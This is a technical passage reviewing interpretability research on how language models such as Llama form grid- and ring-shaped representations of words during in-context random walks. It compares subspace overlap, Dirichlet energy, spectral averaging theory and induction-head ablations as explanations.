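Researchers in reinforcement learning met a similar problem when they trained networks to output the low eigenvectors of an environment's graph. Their usual training objective minimises the total energy of d patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) point out in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* that any rotation of the d lowest eigenvectors minimises this objective equally well. This is true even if all the eigenvalues are different, because the objective gives every pattern the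 same weight.

In *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with d = 10. In six tests on simulated rooms and mazes, networks trained with the usual objective had average absolute cosines of 0.22 to 0.31 with the true eigenvectors. A randomly rotated but otherwise perfect set of ten eigenvectors would average 0.26, so a correct subspace could produce cosines this low. The researchers then gave the patterns decreasing weights, which have the same role as the squared lower bounds in Theorem B.1, and the cosines rose to between 0.78 and 0.99. Their proof that the true eigenvectors are the only solution requires the weights to be distinct and the eigenvalues to be distinct. Square grids and rings have repeated eigenvalues, so no choice of weights would make single-vector cosines reliable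 for them.

### Subspace overlap

The remedy is to compare the two planes as wholes. Let P be the n × k matrix whose columns are the words' positions along the top k principal components, each scaled to length 1, and let Z contain the k low eigenvectors as before. The subspace overlap is

overlap = (1/k) ‖PᵀZ‖² = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢᵀzⱼ)²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The formula uses the cosine between every component and every eigenvector, including those that Park and colleagues leave out. After a 45° turn, all four squared cosines are 0.5. They add up to 2, and dividing by k = 2 gives an overlap of 1.

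The overlap is also the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The singular values of PᵀZ are the cosines of these angles, and they don't change when either set of vectors rotates within its own subspace.

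Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, compared several measures of similarity between subspaces and preferred subspace overlap because it is stable and easy to interpret. Some alternatives give nearly the same value for almost any random pair of subspaces. Others depend on the product of the cosines, so a single right angle gives the worst possible score even if all the other directions match perfectly. With k = 5, subspace overlap would still be 0.8 in that case. Statisticians call this quantity the mean squared canonical correlation, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) lists it among the measures for comparing the representations of two networks.

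The shuffled-label baseline is the same as for the variance captured by k low eigenvectors, because each of the k² squared cosines averages 1/(n − 1):

mean overlap = k/(n − 1).

For k = 2 and n = 16 this is 2/15. Fernandez and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random subspaces.

The published cosines set a lower limit on the overlap because they give two of the four terms in the sum, and the other two cannot be negative. The overlap is at least 0.91 on the grid, where chance is 0.13, and at least 0.88 on the ring, where chance is 0.22. The planes match closely in both cases, regardless of how the individual vectors are oriented.

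On the hexagonal lattice the lower limit is 0.56, compared with 0.07 by chance, but the true value could be almost 1. Turning a perfect layout by 41° would lower both cosines to about 0.75, close to the reported 0.745 and 0.755. Such a turn doesn't require equal eigenvalues, because if the words spread almost equally in both directions, a little noise can determine which direction principal component analysis puts first. The cosines therefore cannot show whether Llama represents the hexagonal lattice less accurately than the grid.

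### Choosing how many eigenvectors to compare

The value of k is part of the hypothesis. A flat drawing of a grid or a ring uses two eigenvectors, so k = 2 tests whether the plane of the activations' first two principal components contains that drawing. One eigenvector is enough to put a line of words in order, so k = 1 is the natural choice for a line.

The cut-off k should never separate eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. On the 4×4 grid, the non-zero eigenvalues begin 0.586, 0.586, 1.172, 2, 2, so k can be 2, 3 or 5 but not 1 or 4. With k = 1, the same perfect grid could score anything from 0 to 1, depending on which combination of the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.586 the software returns first.

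Hauri and colleagues ran into this problem on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. Every non-zero eigenvalue of their graph is shared by at least four eigenvectors. They compared 12-dimensional representations with the low eigenvectors, using the mean cosine of the principal angles instead of the mean squared cosine. They rotated the eigenvectors at random within each group of equal eigenvalues and estimated that even a perfect representation would score only about 0.91. Rotating a complete group leaves the score unchanged, so the maximum can fall below 1 this way only if the cut-off splits a group. Their theorem therefore assumes a gap between the last eigenvalue included and the next one.

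A large k weakens the test because the baseline rises in proportion to k. At k = n − 1, every set of word vectors that varies in all possible directions scores 1, whatever the graph. But a small k can miss structure just outside the top components. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, Park and colleagues found the ring in the second and third components, so an overlap with k = 2 could reach only about 0.5.

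One way around this is to compare the two low eigenvectors with more than two principal components. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a version of the overlap that divides by the smaller subspace's dimension, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. Using four components instead of two on a 16-word graph doubles the chance level to 4/15, so trying several values of k and reporting only the best would exaggerate the match. Repeating the same search on each set of shuffled labels would correct for this.

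For any k, subspace overlap ignores the relative sizes of the components. A grid squashed to a tenth of its height still has an overlap of 1 if its two directions remain the top two components. Hauri and colleagues found a real case on their torus, where their own method and an earlier one both came close to the ceiling for subspace similarity. They then compared squared distances in each representation with commute times, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back. The fit had an R² of 0.95 for their method and 0.67 for the earlier one, because the two methods had stretched the directions of nearly the same subspace by different amounts.

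### How far low energy guarantees overlap

Energy and overlap are related through the way the variance divides among the eigenvectors. Let sⱼ be the share of the variance along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, where λ₁ = 0 belongs to the constant pattern. Write ε for the energy per unit variance. Then

ε = s₂λ₂ + s₃λ₃ + … + sₙλₙ.

The k low eigenvectors have eigenvalues λ₂ to λₖ₊₁. Let q be the share of the variance outside them. That part has an average eigenvalue of at least λₖ₊₂, and the rest has an average of at least λ₂, so ε ≥ (1 − q)λ₂ + qλₖ₊₂. Rearranging gives

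q ≤ (ε − λ₂) / (λₖ₊₂ − λ₂).

On the 4×4 grid with k = 2, λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.586 and λ₄ = 1.172. If the energy per unit variance is 0.7, at most 19.5 per cent of the variance lies outside the plane of the grid layout. This limit rises to 54 per cent at an energy of 0.9 and 100 per cent at 1.172. The average for shuffled labels is 3.2, so the energy must be below 37 per cent of the chance level to guarantee anything about the layout.

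The fourth eigenvector shows that this limit is exact. It is high near two opposite corners of the grid and low near the other two. Word vectors that vary only along this pattern have an energy per unit variance of 1.172, far below chance, because neighbours still have similar values. But none of their variance lies in the plane of the layout, and words at opposite corners of the grid have identical vectors.

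With a second direction, we can calculate an overlap for k = 2. If the fourth eigenvector carries 60 per cent of the variance and an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 carries the other 40 per cent, the energy per unit variance is 1.50, less than half the chance level, but the overlap with the grid layout is exactly 0. A falling energy curve cannot replace a direct test of the layout, because energy can fall even when this overlap is 0.

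Even a small q does not guarantee a high overlap, because the words might vary along only one of the two low eigenvectors. The second principal component would then be mostly noise. If the k-th component carries a share m of the total variance, a similar argument gives

overlap ≥ 1 − q/(km).

With ε = 0.7 and 40 per cent of the variance in the second component, the overlap on the 4×4 grid is at least 0.76. If the second component has only 10 per cent of the variance, the lower bound is about 0.02, which is below chance. Reporting the overlap is therefore more useful when each component's share of the variance is included.

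### Moving a word to another position

A high overlap shows that the grid is present in the activations, but the model might make its predictions without using it. To test this, Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in the text and replaced its first two principal coordinates with those of a target word, averaged over the most recent 200 tokens, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model uses these coordinates as a position on the graph, it should now predict the target word's neighbours.

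They did this in 1,000 random texts, using each of the other words on the graph as the target in turn. Hit@1 is the proportion of cases in which the model's most likely next word is a neighbour of the target.

| Change to the activation | Grid | Ring | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| First two components | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
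| First three components | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The score is above zero even without any change because two words can share a neighbour. On the grid, moving two coordinates more than triples the score, whereas a random vector has no such effect. The first two components, or something that changes with them, therefore influence the prediction.

Park and colleagues also added up the probability that the model gave to the target's neighbours. On the grid, the total was 0.16 with no change, 0.55 after moving two coordinates and 0.65 after moving three. The model normally gives about 90 per cent of its probability to valid neighbours once the text is long enough, so moving the coordinates falls well short of turning one word into another. For the hexagonal lattice, they report a total of 0.69 after moving two coordinates, but say that the three most likely words included a neighbour of the target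 in only 32 per cent of cases. These figures are incompatible because no word on this lattice has more than three neighbours. The two columns are probably swapped for both interventions on this lattice.

The improvement from the third component shows that the model uses information outside the plane of the layout. If Theorem B.1 held exactly on the 4×4 grid, the third component would be the fourth eigenvector, with its high and low corners. Park and colleagues did not publish a cosine for the third component, so their results do not show whether it follows the graph or carries some other information about the word.

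The experiment also does not show how the first two components have their effect. Replacing them makes the activation more like the target word's in two of the directions in which the words differ most. A later layer might then identify the target word and retrieve what followed it earlier in the text, without using the grid layout. The random vector control does not rule this out, because a random vector does not make the activation resemble any particular word's. A better control would replace two other components that vary about as much between words but do not follow the graph. If that worked equally well, the layout would have no special role.

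Park and colleagues call their method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal effect on the predictions but do not fully explain them. They suggest that other directions probably carry richer information, such as information about a word's neighbours. Lepori and colleagues later found that models often cannot flexibly use representations they have learned from the text, even when the graph's structure is clearly present in them.

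## Energy split by eigenvector across the layers of Llama

Yang and colleagues propose a spectral mechanism that could produce the grid without minimising anything. In their account, attention repeatedly mixes each word's vector with the vectors of its neighbours on the graph, which gradually removes every pattern except the slow ones. They prove this for a simplified transformer and compare the predictions with Llama-3.1-8B.

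### Repeated averaging as a low-pass filter

*From Random Polygon to Ellipse* (Davies) shows that a random polygon turns into an ellipse if each point is repeatedly replaced with the midpoint between it and the next. In a polygon with sixteen points, the horizontal positions, read in order around the ring, are a mixture of waves, and each step multiplies the wave with k cycles by cos(πk/16). This factor is 0.981 for the slowest wave, 0.924 for the next and 0 for the fastest. After 50 steps, the slowest wave keeps 38 per cent of its size and the next keeps 2 per cent. The same happens to the vertical positions, and plotting two slow waves of the same frequency against each other gives an ellipse.

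The polygon also shrinks, so the Python program *polygon_average* rescales it after every step. The combined procedure is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies by a matrix and rescales the result until only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues remain.

A low-pass filter damps fast patterns more than slow ones. *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) shows that replacing each node's vector with its neighbours' average multiplies a pattern by 1 − λ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue in a Laplacian normalised by the number of neighbours. These eigenvalues run from 0 to 2. Patterns with eigenvalues near 0 keep most of their size and those near 1 almost vanish, but a pattern at 2 keeps its full size and changes sign. Such a pattern exists on any graph whose nodes can be coloured black and white so that every edge joins opposite colours. A grid is one such graph,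 and averaging flips the sign of its chessboard pattern.

Letting each node also keep part of its own vector solves the problem. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that adding these self-connections reduces the largest eigenvalue from 2 to about 1.5. *Position* (2026) agrees that such averaging favours slow patterns but argues that smaller eigenvalues do not prove it. Proving it requires the factor by which the averaging multiplies each pattern.

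### How one word's vectors converge within a layer

At each position in the text, attention takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights combine four types of connection.

| Type | Positions that word x attends to | What this adds to x |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Occurrences of x | The vector of x |
| Neighbour | Occurrences of x's neighbours on the graph | A weighted average of their vectors |
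| Other | All positions | The same vector for every word |
| Sink | The first token of the text | The same vector for every word |

Only the self and neighbour connections can change the distances between words, because the other two types add the same vector to every word.

Yang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the vectors entering a layer converge as the text gets longer, the vectors leaving it do too. They assume that any occurrence of word x at position k enters the layer within γ/√k of a fixed vector z_x, where γ is a constant, and that attention divides its weight among the permitted words in proportion to how often each has appeared. The distance between the output vectors and their limits also shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as much text. The argument can start at the first layer because every occurrence of a word enters the model with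 the same vector.

Slow convergence could explain why the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* acknowledges that slow convergence may explain this delay better than its own single averaging step does. But it also provides evidence against full convergence. Late in a 1,400-token text, one word's activations at layer 26 still form separate clusters, depending on which word came before. A word's mean activation could therefore follow the theory even if its individual activations do not.

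### The reweighted graph

The walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. On the 4×4 grid, the long-run share of visits, π, is therefore 2/48 for a corner word, 3/48 for any other word on the border (a side word) and 4/48 for an inner word. Attention in proportion to past appearances would therefore give more weight to neighbours nearer the centre. For an inner word, the two side neighbours would get a weight of 3/14 each and the two inner neighbours 4/14 each.

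The averaging therefore follows a weighted graph W, in which

W_xy = A_xy π_x π_y.

Including π_x makes the weight the same in both directions. It doesn't affect the average for x, because it cancels when we divide by the total weight of x's edges, d_x = Σ_y W_xy.

| Edge between | Number of edges | Weight, in units of 1/48² |
|---|---|---|
| Corner and side | 8 | 6 |
| Side and side | 4 | 9 |
| Side and inner | 8 | 12 |
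| Inner and inner | 4 | 16 |

### Convergence across layers

Let ρ_A and ρ_B be the shares of attention on self and neighbour connections. If we leave out the rest of the layer, adding the output of attention to the residual stream changes each word's vector to

z′_x = (1 + ρ_A) z_x + ρ_B Σ_y (W_xy / d_x) z_y + a vector shared by all words.

If averaging over W multiplies a pattern by μ, the whole update multiplies it by 1 + ρ_A + ρ_B μ. The table shows the result on the 4×4 grid with illustrative shares of 10 per cent for self connections and 20 per cent for neighbours. The last column applies when all patterns start with the same squared size and pass through Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers.

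| Pattern | μ | Factor per layer | Squared size after 32 layers, relative to a slowest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.300 | At least 16 |
| Two slowest waves | 0.724 | 1.245 | 1 |
| Next slowest | 0.407 | 1.181 | 0.035 |
| Four patterns with μ = 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 0.0004 |
| Chessboard | −1 | 0.900 | Less than 0.000001 |

The chessboard pattern is no longer a problem, because the 1 in the formula acts as a large self-connection. The 1 also makes the filtering much slower. After ten layers, the next slowest pattern still has 35 per cent of the squared size of one of the slowest waves. If attention replaced the old vector instead of adding to it, that figure would be 0.25 per cent with the same shares.

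Theorem 2 states the general result. Let D now hold the weighted totals d_x, and let M = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), whose eigenvalues are the values of μ. Let X contain the leading eigenvectors of M after the constant pattern, and Y all the rest. If H contains the vector at each word's latest occurrence, then

‖YᵀD^(1/2)H‖ / ‖XᵀD^(1/2)H‖ → 0

as first the length of the text and then the number of layers goes to infinity. In words, the fast patterns become negligible compared with the slow ones.

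The theorem requires a spectral gap, meaning that each layer must favour the patterns in X over those in Y by a fixed margin. The rest of the layer includes a feed-forward network, a nonlinear function that processes each position separately, and it must not cancel this advantage. In the form that the proof needs, the condition is

(m_Y / m_X) × (g_Y / g_X) ≤ 1 − ε for some ε > 0.

Here m_X is the smallest factor by which attention multiplies a pattern in X, and m_Y is the largest factor by which it multiplies a pattern in Y. The rest of the layer scales the X part by at least g_X and the Y part by at most g_Y.

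The condition on the rest of the layer is restrictive. Yang and colleagues show that every invertible linear map has finite bounds of this kind. But in the example above, attention favours the slowest waves by only 5 per cent per layer, so a linear map that stretches some directions 6 per cent more than others can exceed that margin. Nonlinear functions can also break the condition, which requires that vectors with no fast part still have none afterwards. For example, squaring the wave cos θ gives ½ + ½cos 2θ, which contains a wave of twice the frequency. A real feed-forward network can create fast patterns in the same way, so the theorem does not show that Llama must converge to the slow ones.

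The theorem also takes the attention weights as given. A neighbour connection by definition attends to neighbours on the graph, so the theory assumes the model can already find them. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to show how training would produce such attention.

### Why the outer words look compressed

In Park and colleagues' plots, words near the edge of the grid lie closer together than in the spectral layout. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting outer words less often. Yang and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is the averaging, which follows W instead of the original graph.

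We can test this by calculating the layouts. Each number in the table is a word's distance from the drawing's vertical centre line, with the inner words at distance 1. For the averaging layouts, we divide each word's entry in the eigenvectors of M by √d_x, as the theorem requires.

| Layout | Corner word | Side word in a middle row |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 3 | 3 |
| Spectral layout of the original graph | 2.41 | 2.41 |
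| Averaging with equal weights | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| Averaging with the weights in W | 2.33 | 2.47 |

Even the spectral layout of the original graph squeezes the outer columns, because an outer word has no neighbour further out. Averaging pulls the corners in further, which explains why they look compressed. Half of a corner's average comes from the next column, compared with a third for a side word in a middle row if all neighbours count equally. The weights in W raise the side word's share to 4/9, which makes the effect smaller. Koren describes a similar effect in graph drawing, where normalising by the number of neighbours keeps nodes with few neighbours from ending up too far from the rest.

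The equal-weight row also applies to language models whose attention copies only from the previous word, because in a random walk each neighbour precedes a word equally often. Measuring the corners precisely could therefore help distinguish this copying from attention to all past occurrences.

If Yang and colleagues are right, the graph that best matches the activations is W, not the one the experimenter drew. But on a 4×4 grid, the subspaces spanned by each graph's two slowest patterns have an overlap of 0.999, so the choice of graph explains almost none of the gap between 1 and the cosines of about 0.95 that Park and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues compared the layouts only by eye, using Llama's activations at positions 2,360 to 2,560 of the text. Even with an overlap score, it would be hard to tell which graph fits better on a grid this small.

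### Energy in each pattern

As on the original graph, the Dirichlet energy on W splits into a sum over patterns:

Σ over edges of W_xy ‖h_x − h_y‖² = Σᵢ (1 − μᵢ) sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the squared size of pattern i in D^(1/2)H. The energy can therefore fall while the slow patterns grow. Suppose that the squared sizes add up to 1 and the constant pattern is absent. If all fifteen other patterns are equally large, the total energy is 1.07, of which the two slowest waves contribute 0.04. If these two waves grow to 60 per cent of the total size, their energy rises to 0.17 while the total falls to 0.64. When nothing else is left, the total is 0.28, and it can go no lower.

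Yang and colleagues found this combination in Llama. They scaled the word vectors to the same overall size at every layer and plotted the energy of the first five components separately. The overall energy fell from layer to layer, but the energy of the first two components rose, which the overall curve alone would not show. The constant pattern has no energy, so these components are presumably the two slowest waves.

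This split is their evidence that averaging causes the fall in energy, because the vectors lose their fast patterns while the slow ones remain and keep the energy above zero. It counts against minimisation without constraints, but slow patterns would also survive under the minimum spread that Park and colleagues' theorem requires. The slow components also rise partly because of the scaling, since when the overall size is fixed, other patterns must gain any share that the fast ones lose. The plotted energies therefore fit both explanations. They also show changes across layers, whereas Park and colleagues originally found that energy falls as the text gets longer.

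The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the scaled energy stays above zero. It excludes the constant pattern from both X and Y, but averaging preserves that pattern better than any other. In the linear example above, the constant pattern would eventually dominate, and the energy would approach zero unless we subtracted the mean before scaling. Llama may have too few layers for this to happen.

Yang and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why the words' ordinary meanings fade. The words are placed on the grid at random, regardless of meaning, so most of the variation due to meaning lies in fast patterns, which averaging damps. On average, 2/15 of the initial variation lies along the two slowest waves. In the linear version of the theory, the final grid consists of this part of the original differences between words.

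### Attention weights and random jumps

To check their assumption about attention, Yang and colleagues measured how much of Llama's attention fell into the four types. They report over 70 per cent, but the count in their appendix, slightly over 72 per cent, covers only self, neighbour and sink connections. Including "other" connections, which can go to any position, would have made the figure 100 per cent.

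As a baseline for the measured figure, attention spread evenly over a random walk on the 4×4 grid would put 28 per cent of its weight on the current word or its neighbours. Attention sinks raise this baseline much further. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that 46 per cent of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B put, on average, at least 80 per cent of their attention on the first token. If the same is true in graph tracing, the first token receives at least 37 per cent of all attention. Spreading the rest evenly would bring the baseline to about 54 per cent, even if no head followed the graph. The measured figure is higher, but much of it is not evidence for the theory.

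The count also does not measure whether attention divides its weight among the neighbours in the required proportions. If a head always attends to the previous word, all of its attention counts as a neighbour connection, even though it falls on one occurrence of one neighbour.

The theory predicts that a model will tolerate occasional errors in the walk. Yang and colleagues gave the walk a 1 per cent chance of jumping to a uniformly random word at each step, then counted invalid moves over the last 500 tokens. The input's error rate stayed steady, but Llama's predictions gradually became more accurate and eventually followed the grid almost every time.

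Simpler processes would also pass this test. A program could count which words had followed the current one and predict the most common, without averaging any vectors. It would soon ignore the jumps too, because each true neighbour follows far more often than any word reached only by a jump.

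## Random vectors averaged with their neighbours

Language models contain a well-known circuit that does much the same thing as this counting program. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi argues that this circuit explains the model's accuracy on the grid and produces the grid in the plots as a side effect. Park and colleagues had set copying aside partly because they thought it would not explain why the representations reorganise. Arditi replies that the attention heads that make copying possible also mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and that one round of this mixing turns random vectors into a grid.

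### Two heads that recall word pairs

An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit made of two kinds of head. A previous-token head attends from each position to the previous one and copies information about that word forward. An induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions whose preceding word matches the current word, and makes the model more likely to predict the word at those positions.

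Suppose the text begins "apple bird milk" and later returns to "apple". At "bird", a previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the vector. At the second "apple", an induction head finds this information, attends to "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. The induction head needs the previous-token head, because otherwise nothing at "bird" would indicate which word came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the pair as sufficient for this kind of recall in a small model with two layers of attention and nothing else.

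Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so every word recalled this way is a valid next step. If "bird" and "house" have both followed "apple", the model can divide its probability between them without using any information about the rest of the grid.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, calculate when such recall becomes possible. At each point in their walks on 3×3 and 4×4 grids, they check whether another word has already followed the current one at least once or at least twice. This is more realistic than Park and colleagues' memorisation formulas, which treat the words as independent draws. Kapl and colleagues do not treat the resulting curves as upper limits, because a model could learn the graph in other ways.

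### Removing the heads from Llama

Arditi found the two kinds of head by giving Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. A previous-token head attends one position back throughout. In the second half, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how much of their attention fitted each pattern, then zeroed the output of the top heads and measured accuracy on the 4×4 grid. For comparison, Arditi also zeroed four random sets of 32 heads that excluded the top 32 of each kind.

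| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Removing either kind of head lowers accuracy far more than removing random heads. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rises as the text gets longer, but without the previous-token heads it levels off. Even after the largest removals, accuracy stays above the 0.19 expected from guessing evenly among the sixteen words, so the model retains some ability.

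The remaining accuracy is weak evidence against the induction account, because other heads can do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing each model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit from repeated text, depending on the model. The drops in accuracy also need some caution, because setting a head's output to zero can push later layers outside their normal range, and previous-token heads probably serve many purposes besides induction. The random heads do not control for these problems, since they may be less important in general.

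With 32 induction heads removed, the grid is still visible in the plots but accuracy has fallen by more than half, so a clear grid does not guarantee good predictions. This result fits two explanations. The previous-token heads might produce the grid and separately provide input to the induction heads, in which case the grid is a byproduct. Or the induction heads might use the grid itself to find the next word. In either case, removing the previous-token heads would damage both the grid and the predictions.

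Arditi also judged the plots by eye. Measuring the edge share or subspace overlap in each condition would show whether removing the induction heads weakened the grid, even if it was still visible.

### Predicting pairs that never occurred

A model cannot rely on recalling exact word pairs to predict a pair that is missing from the text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-27B on such missing pairs in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They assigned four words, instead of one, to each position of a 4×4 grid. They generated the text by walking over the grid and randomly choosing one of the four words at each step. They also kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the text. The model still gave higher scores to valid next words than to invalid ones on these pairs, but by a smaller margin than on pairs that appeared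 in the text.

The four words at each position had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models can also match words that are similar but not identical. If the text contained "dog" followed by "bread", such a head could predict "bread" after "cat". The experiment therefore rules out only recall of exact pairs, and repeating it with four unrelated words at each position would be a stronger test.

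Hosseini and colleagues also inserted a short test walk into a 1,024-token walk on a 6×6 grid. Including the same test walk once near the start made almost no difference to the model's scores, which they take as a sign that it does not rely on copying alone. But a walk of that length already contains each ordered pair of neighbours eight or nine times. One more occurrence should barely affect a model that copies pairs, so the result is mainly evidence against copying longer sequences.

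### One round of averaging on a ring

Arditi's toy model contains no language model. It gives each of the sixteen words on the 4×4 grid a random vector eᵢ with 4,096 entries, drawn independently from a normal distribution. A plot of these vectors' first two principal components shows no structure. Each word then receives the average of its neighbours' vectors, once:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i).

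A plot of the new vectors shows a clear grid. The sum mimics the effect that previous-token heads might have on mean activations. In a random walk, each neighbour precedes a word about equally often, so averaging over many occurrences gives the word's own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

We can calculate the effect exactly on a 16-node ring. Before averaging, every wave has the same expected variance. A node's two neighbours are one step to either side, so averaging them multiplies the wave with k cycles by cos(2πk/16). Adding the node's own vector makes the factor 1 + cos(2πk/16), and the wave's expected variance becomes proportional to the square of that factor.

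| Cycles k | Eigenvalue | (1 + cos(2πk/16))² | Share of variance before | Share of variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.152 | 3.70 | 13.3% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 0.586 | 2.91 | 13.3% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 1.235 | 1.91 | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2.765 | 0.38 | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 3.414 | 0.09 | 13.3% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 3.848 | 0.01 | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 6.7% | 0 |

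The shares combine the sine and the cosine for each k from 1 to 7. The slowest pair now has the most variance, so the top two principal components are the ring's low eigenvectors, apart from a small error due to the random draw. Multiplying each share by its eigenvalue and adding the products gives an energy per unit variance of 0.8. Dividing by 16 gives an edge share of 0.05, compared with 0.133 for shuffled labels and a minimum of 0.0095.

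The distances between words give the same edge share. If we set the squared distance between neighbours to 1, words two steps apart have a squared distance of 2.5 and all other pairs have 3. The ring has 16 pairs of neighbours, 16 pairs two steps apart and 88 others, so the edge share is 16 / (16 + 40 + 264) = 0.05. Words three steps apart are as far from each other as words on opposite sides of the ring. The plot still shows a complete ring because principal component analysis keeps only the slowest waves and leaves out the other 63 per cent of the variance.

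| Vectors on a 16-node ring | Edge share | Subspace overlap, k = 2 | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Random, after one round of averaging | 0.050 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Perfect circle | 0.0095 | 1 | 0.975 |

One round of averaging produces an almost perfect overlap and an edge share well below chance, even though it does not minimise the energy. For Arditi's 4×4 grid, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 0.98 and an edge share of 0.113, compared with 0.200 by chance. The cosines that Park and colleagues measured in Llama imply an overlap of at least 0.91.

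Subspace overlap is especially easy to raise this way because it depends only on which waves come first, not on how far ahead they are. If the neighbours' average had only a fifth of the weight of the word's own vector, the edge share on the ring would be 0.110, not far below chance, but the overlap would still be above 0.8.

### Neighbour averaging as a baseline

A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, would not reveal any of this. In the ring example, there are about 21 trillion ways to assign sixteen vectors to sixteen nodes, and only the ring's 32 rotations and reflections give an edge share as low as 0.05. The test would therefore give an extremely small p-value. We would be right to reject the hypothesis that the vectors are unrelated to the graph, but the relationship could exist simply because each word's vector contains a trace of the word before it.

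Neighbour averaging is a stronger baseline because it already includes this local effect. Applying it to a real model requires word vectors that do not reflect the graph. A researcher can get them by giving the model the same words in random order, with the same frequencies as in the walk, and averaging each word's activations at the layer of interest. Previous-token heads still operate on this text, but over many occurrences they add roughly the same mixture to every word. The researcher then assigns the words to the nodes as in the real experiment, adds a multiple w of the neighbours' average to each vector and computes the scores. Repeating this with many random placements of the words gives a range of scores to compare with the model's score on the walk.

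A closer imitation would use the current and previous words to build a vector for each position in the walk, then average these vectors over the same window as the real activations. This would include the noise that arises because some pairs occur more often than others.

To avoid making the baseline look weak, the researcher could set the weight w so that the baseline has the same edge share as the model, then compare the scores that this choice does not fix. On a ring, for example, they could check whether the vectors for words eight steps apart are further apart than those for words three steps apart. One round of averaging cannot produce that difference from unrelated vectors.

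A low enough energy can also rule out a single round of averaging. For unrelated vectors of equal length, no value of w brings the expected edge share below about 0.045 on the 16-node ring or 0.10 on the 4×4 grid. A lower value would require something more, such as the repeated averaging across layers that Yang and colleagues propose.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a 1,400-token walk on a 16-word ring and found an energy of 0.828 at layer 26. Their formula counts each word's variance once for each of its neighbours, so on a ring it gives half the energy per unit variance used here. The converted value is 1.66, with an edge share of 0.104. One round of averaging random vectors with w = 0.26 would give the same edge share. The energy is below chance, but it is not evidence of anything beyond weak mixing with neighbouring words.

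### How real heads differ from the toy model

A real head multiplies the previous word's vector by a matrix before adding it. In Llama-3.1-8B this matrix has a rank of at most 128, while the activation has 4,096 dimensions, so a single head cannot copy a whole vector. Arditi acknowledges that the matrix could substantially change the copied information.

Neighbour averaging produces a ring only if the copied information points in roughly the same direction as the previous word's own vector. Suppose instead that, in the ring calculation, the heads write this information into directions unrelated to the words' own vectors, with the same strength as in the toy model. The variance in wave k is then proportional to 1 + cos²(2πk/16), which is as large for the fast wave with k = 7 as for the slowest wave, and larger still for the pattern that flips sign at every step. As a result, neighbouring words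 are no closer together than distant ones, and the edge share is 0.136, slightly above chance.

Arditi has some evidence that the copied information shifts a word's activation towards the previous word. Instead of averaging each word's activations, Arditi plotted the last 200 positions of a walk separately, in the plane of the first two principal components. When "math" follows "plane" or "egg", its activations tend to lie between the average positions of "math" and the preceding word. But this plane is the one in which the grid is clearest, so the plot does not show what happens in the other dimensions. Comparing the heads' outputs directly with the previous word's vector would be a better test.

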